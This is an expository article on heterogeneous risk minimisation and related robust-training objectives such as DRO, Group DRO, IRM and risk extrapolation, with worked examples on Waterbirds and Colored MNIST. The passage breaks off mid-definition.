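# Heterogeneous risk minimisation: finding hidden subpopulations and using them as training environments

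## Hidden subpopulations and why average error conceals them

Heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM) is a machine-learning method for data that come from several sources or populations when nobody recorded which example came from which. Liu, Hu and colleagues introduced it in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021). It is one of several methods that divide pooled data into parts with different statistical behaviour and then train one predictor to work in every part. Liu and colleagues point out that pooled data without source labels are common because teams now assemble large datasets by merging smaller ones, often without keeping the labels.

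In an invented example, two clinics pool 10,000 chest X-rays, 9,500 from the first and 500 from the second, in a file that doesn't record which clinic each image came from. A model trained on the file misreads 2% of the first clinic's images and 40% of the second's. That is 190 mistakes plus 200, so the overall error is only 3.9% and the model looks good. Nobody can see the second clinic's 40% error rate from the file, because nothing in it links those 200 mistakes to a common source.

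Training on such a file tends to produce this kind of model. A model with parameters $\theta$ takes an input $x$, such as an image, and predicts a label $y$, such as a diagnosis. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how bad each prediction is. The *risk* of the model is its expected loss over the distribution $P$ that produces the data:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))].$$

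Since $P$ is unknown, ordinary training minimises the average loss over the $N$ training examples instead. This is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM):

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

For groups with population shares $\alpha_g$ and risks $R_g$, the overall risk is $\sum_g \alpha_g R_g$, in which the second clinic has a weight of 0.05. Suppose another model would halve the second clinic's error from 40% to 20% but raise the first clinic's from 2% to 3.2%. Average error would rise from 3.9% to 4.0%, so ERM selects the original model despite its 40% error at the second clinic. Liu and colleagues summarise this in their conference slides as "Overall Good = Majority Perfect + Minority Bad".

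Each clinic here is an *environment*, meaning a part or source of the data with its own joint distribution $P^e(X,Y)$ of inputs and labels. A *subpopulation* or *group* is a subset of examples that share some attribute. In benchmarks, it is usually defined by a combination of the label and one other attribute. These terms are used loosely, and Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) treat "domain", "environment" and "group" as synonyms in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. *Latent heterogeneity* means differences between subpopulations in how inputs relate to labels that are present in the data but not recorded.

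### Waterbirds

Most work in this area uses datasets with known groups, so that researchers can hide the groups from the learner and still check the result. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built the best-known one, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

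The table lists all four groups, with counts from *ExMap* (2024) and the test errors of an ERM model from slides by Sagawa and colleagues.

| Group | Training images | Share | Test error under ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.4% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 21% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 40% |

Some later papers assign these figures to the wrong groups. The introduction of *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) and a table in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) both list waterbirds on water as the largest group and landbirds on water as the smallest. In the original dataset, the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images.

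Weighting the four errors by the group shares gives an average error of about 2.7%, which matches the paper's average accuracy of 97.3%. Waterbirds on land contribute less than half a percentage point of that error, so if the model classified all of them correctly and nothing else changed, the average error would still be 2.2%. Because average error is so insensitive to performance on this group, the field reports *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which here is 60.0%.

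The background is a *spurious* or *variant* feature, meaning that its relation to the label changes between environments. The bird's shape and plumage are *invariant* features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. A classifier that used the background and ignored the bird would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and wrong on every image in the two small groups. Using the bird's features as well could lower the average training error, which ERM minimises, by at most 5 percentage points.

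The network can also memorise the remaining 5%, which makes the problem harder to spot. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained fitted the training set perfectly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so checking training error by group would have revealed no problem, even with the group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues describe the usual pattern as learning the background for the majority and memorising the exceptions, but memorised exceptions do not help the network classify new images.

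Average accuracy is also a poor guide when choosing between training runs. When Sagawa and colleagues retrained the ERM model with a strong penalty on large weights, average test accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. When they stopped training early instead, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is not limited to the bird images. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up about 1% of the data. ERM scored 94.8% on average there and 41.1% on the worst group. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the gap was smaller, at 82.5% against 65.7%.

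In the Waterbirds test set, half the birds of each type are on land and half are on water, which gives enough images to measure accuracy on the small groups. A validation set drawn at random from the skewed data, a quarter the size of the training set, would hold about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single image would change the measured accuracy for that group by seven points. To compute average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set.

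### Changed proportions and changed relations

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one a model meets in use. Two sorts matter here. In the first, the groups stay as they are and only their shares change. *Mind the GAP* (2024) writes the training distribution as $\sum_g \alpha_g p_g$ and the test distribution as $\sum_g \beta_g p_g$, with the same group distributions $p_g$ in both, and calls this subpopulation shift. For a fixed model the change in risk is then

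$$R_{\text{test}}-R_{\text{train}}=\sum_g(\beta_g-\alpha_g)R_g.$$

With two groups, this reduces to the change in one group's share times the gap between the two risks. If the second clinic's share rises from 5% to 50%, the error of the X-ray model rises by 0.45 × 0.38, about 17 points, to 21%. In Waterbirds, spreading each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds raises the average error from 2.7% to about 13%, with no change in the model. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) analyses the general case, in which the damage depends on how far the shares move, how far apart the group risks are, and whether the shares shift towards the high-risk groups. If all groups have equal risk, changing their shares does no harm. Since future shares are rarely known, this is the best argument for caring about the worst group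 even when only average performance matters.

The second sort is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, $P(Y\mid X)$, often called concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a moved threshold. If one clinic calls a measurement above 5 positive and another uses 6, a patient at 5.5 has different labels in the two places, and reweighting the first clinic's patients cannot teach a model the second clinic's rule. The same paper notes that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. Methods that aim at invariance therefore have to assume that some features $\Phi(X)$ have the same relation to the label, $P^e(Y\mid\Phi(X))$, in every environment $e$.

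The two kinds overlap more than their definitions suggest. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with a water background show a waterbird. If each type of bird were spread evenly across the backgrounds, the figure would be 23%. Changing only the group shares would therefore greatly change the relation between background and label. The relation between the whole image and the label would stay the same, because the bird is visible in the image. When the input does not determine the label, that relation changes too, as the next dataset shows.

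### Colored MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a synthetic task made from the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Its construction has three steps.

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Colour the digit red for final label 1 and green for final label 0, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

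Colour therefore agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases in all three, so no predictor based on shape alone can score higher than that. In the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label in 85% of cases, so the spurious feature is the better predictor and ERM relies on it. The ERM network in the paper reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment, where guessing would give 50%. A network given only grey images scored 73.0% in the test environment.

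$P(Y\mid X)$ differs between environments even for the same image. By Bayes' rule, a red 7 has label 1 with probability 0.92 in the first training environment, 0.96 in the second and 0.25 in the test environment. Yet each of the four groups formed by label and colour has the same distribution of digits in all three environments, and only the groups' shares differ. A learner that knew these groups could reweight them to resemble the test data. Knowing only the two training environments would not be enough, because colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time in any mixture of them.

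Scores on Colored MNIST from different papers are mostly not comparable. Researchers vary the number of images and the label noise, which limits how accurately shape can predict the label (up to 90% with 10% noise). *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) has 30,000 images in each training environment and 10,000 in the test environment, while *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) changes the task to telling even digits from odd. Pezeshki and colleagues keep the colour correlations but choose settings on validation data that resemble the training data, and they remark that the original work used the test environment for this. They also report worst-group accuracy, on which ERM gets 10%, whereas the original work reports accuracy over the whole test environment.

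### Why group labels are missing

Much of this problem would be solved, or at least smaller, if every dataset came with the right group labels. The most obvious obstacle is expense, since somebody has to look at each example and record an attribute that the main task does not need. Pezeshki and colleagues add that the labels inherit the annotators' biases. Privacy is another obstacle. Creager and colleagues mention sensitive attributes that are hard to define or impossible to collect, and these are often the attributes along which unequal performance matters most. They also describe the opposite problem, in which a medical image has plenty of metadata, such as the device, hospital and department, but it is unclear which of these to divide the data by.

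The last obstacle, which money and permission would not remove, is that nobody may have thought of the relevant attribute. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) points out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid, central and peripheral tumours, and that a model can do well on the label but badly on one of its subtypes. It found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Checking a model against recorded attributes helps only if the failure corresponds to one of them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues that in medical imaging it often does not, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same argument about properties of the image signal that clinical logs omit. Training methods that use group labels have this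 weakness too, because they assume that the relevant groups are known, as *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) observes.

The common response has two steps. An algorithm first divides the training examples into inferred environments. A second round of training then looks for a predictor that holds up across these environments, as if they had been recorded with the data. Creager and colleagues use the bias of an ordinary ERM model to make the division. In Waterbirds, a first model that relied wholly on the background would be wrong on exactly the 240 mismatched birds. If those birds form one environment and the rest form another, the background predicts opposite labels in the two, while the bird predicts the same label in both. HRM alternates between the two steps instead of doing each once. The approach is still in use, for instance in *ProME* (2026), which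 infers environments without group labels for the training data.

The second step is older than the first. Researchers designed its training objectives for data whose groups or environments were already recorded.

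## Worst-case objectives: over examples, over groups, over environments

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average loss of ordinary training with the highest expected loss over a set of distributions:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ R_Q(\theta),$$

where $R_Q(\theta)$ is the model's risk when the data come from the distribution $Q$. The *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$ holds the test distributions that the model should be ready for. If it holds only the training distribution, the objective is the ordinary risk again. DRO methods differ mainly in how they choose this set, and the choice also decides whether they need group labels.

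Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and another makes up 10%. Predictor A errs on 5% of the large group and 60% of the small one, while predictor B errs on 20% of each. Average error is 10.5% for A and 20% for B, so ERM selects A. That is the right choice unless the small group's share grows past about 27%, when A starts to make more mistakes than B.

### Distributions near the training data

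The most common uncertainty sets contain every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. One family of distances is the *f-divergences*, $D_f[q\,\|\,p]=\mathbb{E}_p[f(q/p)]$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Taking $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the Pearson divergence. If $r=q/p$ is the weight on each example, DRO becomes a game between a learner and an imaginary adversary:

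$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{r\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_p[r(x,y)\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))]\quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}_p[r]=1,\ \ \mathbb{E}_p[f(r)]\le\delta.$$

Without using group labels, the adversary moves weight onto high-loss examples, up to the budget $\delta$, and the learner minimises the reweighted loss.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is a close relative, and it is easier to picture because it is the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of the examples. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, write it as

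$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{w}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{with}\quad w_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i w_i=1,\ \ w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

No example can have more than $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight, so the maximum is reached when all the weight is on the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses.

The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another:

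$$W_p(Q,P)=\inf_\gamma\left(\int c(z,z')^p\,d\gamma(z,z')\right)^{1/p}.$$

Here $c(z,z')$ is the cost of changing example $z$ into $z'$, and $\gamma$ is a plan for moving the mass of one distribution onto the other. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) explain in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that an f-divergence set around a finite sample can only reweight the examples in that sample, while a Wasserstein set also contains distributions with inputs outside the sample. For example, an f-divergence set can give more weight to the 56 images of waterbirds on land, but only a Wasserstein set can include slightly different images.

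### Why reweighting single examples changes so little

For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, the 0–1 loss of each example is either 0 or 1. If the error rate is at least $\alpha$, the worst share $\alpha$ consists entirely of mistakes. Otherwise mistakes fill a fraction error/$\alpha$ of it. Zhai and colleagues therefore get

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{error}}{\alpha}\right).$$

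This never falls as the error rises, so CVaR can never rank B ahead of A. At $\alpha=0.5$, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.40. At $\alpha=0.2$, they score 0.525 and 1. At $\alpha=0.1$, the small group's true share, both score 1. The adversary upweights A's mistakes regardless of group. Of A's 10.5 percentage points of error, 4.5 come from the large group and 6 from the small one, but CVaR does not depend on how concentrated the errors are in that tenth of the population.

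The tie at $\alpha=0.1$ is a separate problem. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) points out that when every available classifier has an error rate above $\alpha$, CVaR equals 1 for all of them, so all are equally optimal. On Waterbirds, with $\alpha$ set to the smallest group's share of 1.2%, the ERM model would score 1 because its average error is above 1.2%. It would still score 1 if it classified that whole group correctly.

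*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves the corresponding result for f-divergences. Under the 0–1 loss, the classifier with the lower ordinary risk also has the lower worst-case risk, unless the worst-case risk has already reached 1. For the Pearson divergence, a classifier with error $\varepsilon$ has a worst-case risk of $\varepsilon+\sqrt{\delta\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$, capped at 1. With $\delta=0.5$, the worst-case risk is 32% for A and 48% for B.

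The problem can persist even with the smooth substitutes for the 0–1 loss normally used in training, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues show that if the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, DRO with the usual classification losses still yields the best classifier for the training distribution. They also show that with finite data and a limited model that outputs a single score, any stationary point of the DRO objective (where its gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers. It may bring real robustness in regression, where the training loss can also be the test loss, but in classification it need not reduce the number of mistakes under a shift.

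This is one reason DRO is criticised as over-pessimistic, a term used in two senses. Hu and colleagues use it for the collapse back to the ordinary classifier. Sagawa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues mean that a large uncertainty set trains the model for distributions that will never occur. Both problems arise because each example's weight can vary independently of the others. The worst distribution is then a collection of unrelated hard examples, some probably mislabelled, that resembles no population the model is likely to be used on.

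### Moving whole groups at once

If independent weights are the trouble, the obvious remedy is to tie them together. Hu and colleagues assign each training example to a *latent category* $z$ and allow only the shares of the categories to change, while $p(x,y\mid z)$ stays fixed. Despite the name, the user has to supply the categories. For the Pearson divergence and a moderate $\delta$, the worst-case risk is then

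$$R+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z-R)^2},$$

which is the average risk plus a multiple of the spread between the categories. In the example, the spread is 16.5 points for A and zero for B. At the same $\delta=0.5$ as before, A now scores 22% and B 20%. The divergence and the budget are unchanged, and grouping the examples is enough to reverse the ranking.

Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models on eight datasets, using class labels or finer categories within them as the groups, which gave 12 comparisons under the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The grouped method had a lower worst-case error than ERM in 11 of them, and the ungrouped method in only two. On a letter-recognition task with classes as groups, worst-case error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for ungrouped DRO and 22.5% for grouped DRO. Ordinary error rose from 14.3% for ERM to 15.2% for ungrouped DRO and 19.3% for grouped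 DRO. The evaluation used the same categories as the training, so it shows the benefit of a correct grouping but gives little evidence about the effect of a wrong one.

*Group DRO* goes further and admits every mixture of the known groups. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g R_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\ \max_g R_g(\theta),$$

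where $\Delta_m$ is the set of all possible shares for $m$ groups. A's worst group has 60% error and B's has 20%, so Group DRO selects B. It needs a group label for every training example but none at test time.

Even with the labels, the objective does little for a network that can fit every training example, because the training loss is then close to zero in all groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard settings, worst-group test accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% under both ERM and Group DRO, though on Waterbirds it rose from 60.0% under ERM to 76.9% under Group DRO. Large gains came only with regularisation strong enough to stop the network from fitting every training example. A heavy penalty on the weights brought Group DRO to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, and early stopping brought it to 86.0% and 88.3%, with 77.7% on MultiNLI. The same measures lowered the worst-group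 accuracy of ERM on Waterbirds, because a model that cannot fit every example must do worse on some, and under ERM those are in the small groups.

Models also generalise worse on small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the heavy penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune, so that training puts more weight on small groups. Jo and colleagues treat this weakness as a second kind of uncertainty. Their uncertainty set contains mixtures $\sum_g\beta_gQ_g$ in which the shares $\beta_g$ can take any values and each $Q_g$ can lie within a Wasserstein distance $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ of the observed group. They measure that distance on the network's internal features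 because distances between raw pixels mean little.

Whether Group DRO is also too pessimistic depends on how the group proportions change. In the example, it raises average error by 9.5 points at the present proportions to protect against a population that may never occur. But a population with many more members of the small group could plausibly exist, unlike the worst case over single examples.

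### Replies that need no group labels

Zhai and colleagues avoid the collapse by changing the classifier instead of the uncertainty set. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate and at most one of them misclassifies any given example. A predictor that picks one of the five uniformly at random each time is still 90% accurate, but no example has an expected loss above 0.2. Its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is therefore 0.2, compared with 1 for each model alone. Their method trains such a collection by boosting, adding models one at a time on reweighted data. The improvement comes from spreading the mistakes more evenly across examples, and it helps only where people will accept randomised predictions.

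*Adversarially reweighted learning* leaves the classifier alone and restricts the adversary. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, designed it for cases where law or privacy rules out collecting attributes such as race. A second model $f_\phi$ looks at each input and label and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which sets the example's weight:

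$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell(h_\theta(x_i),y_i),\qquad \lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)=1+n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}.$$

The two models train in alternation. The adversary is limited to simple functions, so it can single out one example only if a simple function can. It therefore has to find regions where mistakes are concentrated. Lahoti and colleagues call these errors *computationally identifiable*, unlike the scattered errors that label noise produces.

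The running example shows why the restriction matters. Suppose $f_\phi$ outputs 1 on the small group and 0 elsewhere. The weights are then 11 and 1, the small group carries 55% of the total, and A's weighted error is 35%. If B's mistakes follow no pattern that $f_\phi$ can express, B stays at 20% and ranks first. If $f_\phi$ is instead flexible enough to mark exactly the examples that each predictor gets wrong, the weighted errors become 55% for A and 60% for B, so A ranks first, as it does under ERM.

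Lahoti and colleagues got their best results with a linear adversary. They tested their method on predictions of income, law-school admission and reoffending, and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They report that AUC improved for the worst-off group on all three datasets and overall on two. The gain depends on membership of the hidden group being partly predictable from the inputs and labels, as race is from postcodes. Noisy labels made the results worse.

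### Environments that all mislead in the same direction

Group DRO protects against any mixture of the groups it receives. This may not be enough when the groups are environments, as in Colored MNIST. In both training environments, a rule based on colour is wrong at most 20% of the time, while a rule based on shape is wrong 25% of the time. The colour rule therefore has the lower error in every mixture of the two, so Group DRO keeps using colour. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) reports that Group DRO over these two environments reached 22.3% accuracy in the test environment, little better than ERM's 17.1%.

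Group DRO would select shape if its groups were the four combinations of label and colour, because the colour rule is wrong on every image in two of those groups, while the shape rule is wrong on only a quarter of the images in each group. Group DRO works only if the spurious feature fails in at least one group, and it doesn't fail in either of the two training environments.

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) uses the environments in another way. It looks at how the relation between feature and label changes from one to the next, and rejects features for which it changes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it, and requires the same $w$ to be optimal everywhere:

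$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

For squared error and cross-entropy, this means that the average label given $\Phi(X)$ must be the same in all environments, wherever they share values of $\Phi(X)$. Solving one optimisation inside another is hard, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

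$$\min_\Phi\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2.$$

If the gradient is nonzero, multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in environment $e$, so the classifier isn't optimal there.

We can work this out by hand on Colored MNIST. Code the label, shape and colour as $+1$ or $-1$, and use the loss $\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$. For a predictor equal to $c$ times the colour, the gradient is $c(c-m_e)$, where $m_e$ is the average product of colour and label. This average is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so only $c=0$ removes both penalties. For a predictor equal to $c$ times the shape, the average product is 0.5 in both environments, so $c=0.5$ removes both penalties. With a large enough $\lambda$, the penalty rules out colour, and shape gives a lower loss than always predicting zero. The trained IRM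 network reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, though Pezeshki and colleagues object that its settings were chosen using that same environment in the original work.

Both methods aim for low error in unseen environments, but they cover different ranges of environments. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the solution that minimises the worst risk over the training environments is, under mild conditions, also a stationary point of some weighted average of their risks. It can therefore interpolate between those environments, but there is no reason to expect it to work outside them.

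### Risk extrapolation

*Risk extrapolation* (REx) stays closer to Group DRO and enlarges its uncertainty set. Its minimax form lets the weights on the $m$ environments fall below zero, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_{e=1}^m\lambda_eR_e(\theta)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^mR_e(\theta).$$

With $\lambda_{\min}=0$ this is Group DRO. Negative weights extend the difference between the environments beyond what the data contain. The colour rule has errors of 20% and 10% in the training environments, and weights of 8 and −7 give a weighted error of 90%, equal to its error in the test environment. Much smaller negative weights are enough to reject colour. At $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$ the colour rule's worst-case weighted error is 25%, the same as the shape rule's, and for any lower $\lambda_{\min}$ the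 shape rule has the smaller error.

A simpler version, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risks:

$$\sum_{e=1}^mR_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\bigr).$$

With the same settings as IRM, V-REx reached 68.7% in the Colored MNIST test environment and the minimax form reached 66.1%. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) replaced the variance in the penalty with its square root to give it a firmer theoretical basis. The objective is then the average risk plus a multiple of the spread of risks across environments, as in Hu and colleagues' formula for grouped DRO. The implied weights on the environments are all positive when the multiple is small, but some become negative when it is large, and the objective then extrapolates.

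However, risks can differ between environments even when the relation is invariant. If one environment has noisier labels, a predictor based on the right features will have unequal risks, and V-REx will push it towards being equally bad everywhere. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that REx did poorly on synthetic tasks of this kind where IRM succeeded. REx did better than IRM on versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits, classes or shades also differed between environments.

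| Objective | Shifts it covers | Labels needed in training |
|---|---|---|
| f-divergence DRO, CVaR | Any reweighting of examples within a budget | None |
| Wasserstein DRO | Small changes to the examples themselves | None |
| Adversarially reweighted learning | Reweightings that a simple function of input and label can express | None |
| Group DRO | Any mixture of the known groups | Group of each example |
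| REx | Mixtures of the known environments, and extrapolations from them | Environment of each example |
| IRM | Changes in how variant features relate to the label | Environment of each example |

### When IRM fails

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that the linear form of IRM, which IRMv1 approximates, can fail on a task almost identical to Colored MNIST. They reduce each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. With Colored MNIST's original percentages, linear IRM finds the shape-only predictor. They then change the percentages so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Full IRM still ignores colour and predicts 0.8 in the direction of the shape. Linear IRM predicts 0.96 when colour agrees with shape and 0.29 when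 it doesn't. In a test environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the squared losses are 0.18 for full IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for linear IRM. All three make the same yes-or-no decisions, so they are equally accurate and differ only in confidence.

This happens because the gradient condition only rules out predictors that would improve if all their outputs were scaled by the same factor. A predictor can satisfy it while still using colour. Extra environments of the same kind don't help, because the condition is linear in the rate at which colour disagrees with the label. A predictor that satisfies it at two different rates therefore satisfies it at every rate, including the one in the test environment. Kamath and colleagues also show that IRM is fragile in finite samples. Even an invariant feature will agree with the label at slightly different rates in two samples,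 so a strict constraint would reject it.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many environments IRM needs. In their model, a label of $+1$ or $-1$ shifts the means of some invariant features in the same way in every environment, and the means of $d_e$ other features by amounts that depend on the environment. If the observed input is a linear function of all these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor only when the number of environments $E$ exceeds $d_e$, so 100 varying features would require at least 101 environments.

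The proof depends on counting equations. A predictor can combine the varying features along a direction $p$ chosen so that

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the mean and variance of those features and $\tilde\mu$ is a constant. These are $E$ equations in $d_e$ unknowns, so when $E\le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, a solution exists. Along that direction the best coefficient is $2\tilde\mu$ in every training environment. The combination passes IRM's test although it consists of variant features, and since it carries extra information about the label, it also lowers the training risk. IRM therefore selects it. Colored MNIST has one varying feature and two environments, which may be part of the reason why IRM works there.

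Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more negative result for non-linear data. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training environments and all features elsewhere. In high dimensions, almost no training example falls outside the region near the training environments, so the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, the predictor behaves like an ERM predictor on nearly every example, and if the correlations there have reversed strongly enough, it is wrong on almost all of them. The same arguments apply to V-REx and similar objectives. A low penalty is therefore poor evidence of invariance, since a bad predictor can have a very small one. The theorem does not prove that training would find such a predictor, and some non-linear experiments with few environments have had good results.

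Two papers answer some of these criticisms. For a fixed model on a two-class problem, Creager and colleagues prove that the division of the data that most increases a softened IRMv1 penalty also most violates a softened version of the invariance condition. This supports their use of the penalty to find environments, but it doesn't show that minimising the penalty finds invariant features. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a "reciprocal twin" of IRM. On one variant of Colored MNIST, its best test risk was 0.29, against 0.47 for the best IRMv1 run, 0.73 for ERM and 0.24 for an ideal reference model. On a harder variant the gap was small, at 0.64 against 0.69, which is the loss of a model that always gives each class a probability of one half. These improvements on synthetic tasks don't show how many environments real data would need, and on standard benchmarks IRM and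 V-REx do about as well as ERM.

### All possible environments as the target of HRM

HRM adopts the most demanding of these worst cases. Liu and colleagues define its goal as

$$\arg\min_f\ \max_{e\in\mathrm{supp}(\mathcal{E})}\ \mathcal{L}(f\mid e),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(f\mid e)$ is the risk of predictor $f$ in environment $e$ and $\mathrm{supp}(\mathcal{E})$ contains all possible environments, including those absent from the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* has the same target, and an example there shows how much it rules out. Let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus noise, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus a little more noise. When the noise in $Y$ has variance 10, the best linear predictor gives $X_2$ a weight of 10/11, and at variance 20 the weight is 20/21. Another possible environment could fix $X_2$ at a million regardless of $Y$, or at any larger number. A predictor with any weight on $X_2$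 therefore has no limit on its worst-case loss, and the only safe choice is $X_1$ alone.

Nobody can solve this problem without further assumptions, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because the data contain no information about environments missing from them. They assume that some function $\Phi^*(X)$ of the input has the same relation to the label in every possible environment, and that it contains everything in the input that helps predict the label, up to independent noise. They also assume that the relation between the label and the rest of the input can change arbitrarily. Under the first two assumptions, they prove that the best predictor in the worst case is $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi^*(X)]$, the average label given the invariant features.

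The minimax problem over unseen environments thus becomes a search for the most informative member of the invariance set, which contains the representations that make the label independent of the environment once we condition on them. This also partly answers the charge of over-pessimism, since the assumptions exclude any environment in which the invariant features stop predicting the label. If those assumptions are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. The search needs several environments to compare, but Liu and colleagues designed HRM for pooled data with no environment labels.

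## Which divisions of the data help a learner

If a whole dataset counts as one environment, every feature is invariant because there is no second environment for comparison. The most informative invariant predictor then uses the entire input, as ERM does. Dividing the data helps only when it rules out features that would predict poorly in other environments, so Liu and colleagues judge a division by which features remain invariant across its parts.

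### The invariance set

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a random variable that gives the environment of each example. In symbols, the *invariance set* is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}}=\{\Phi(X):\ Y\perp\mathcal{E}\mid\Phi(X)\}=\{\Phi(X):\ H[Y\mid\Phi(X)]=H[Y\mid\Phi(X),\mathcal{E}]\}.$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the label in bits. If $\Phi(X)$ is in the set, finding out where an example came from does not reduce that uncertainty. The *maximal invariant predictor* is the member that carries the most information about the label:

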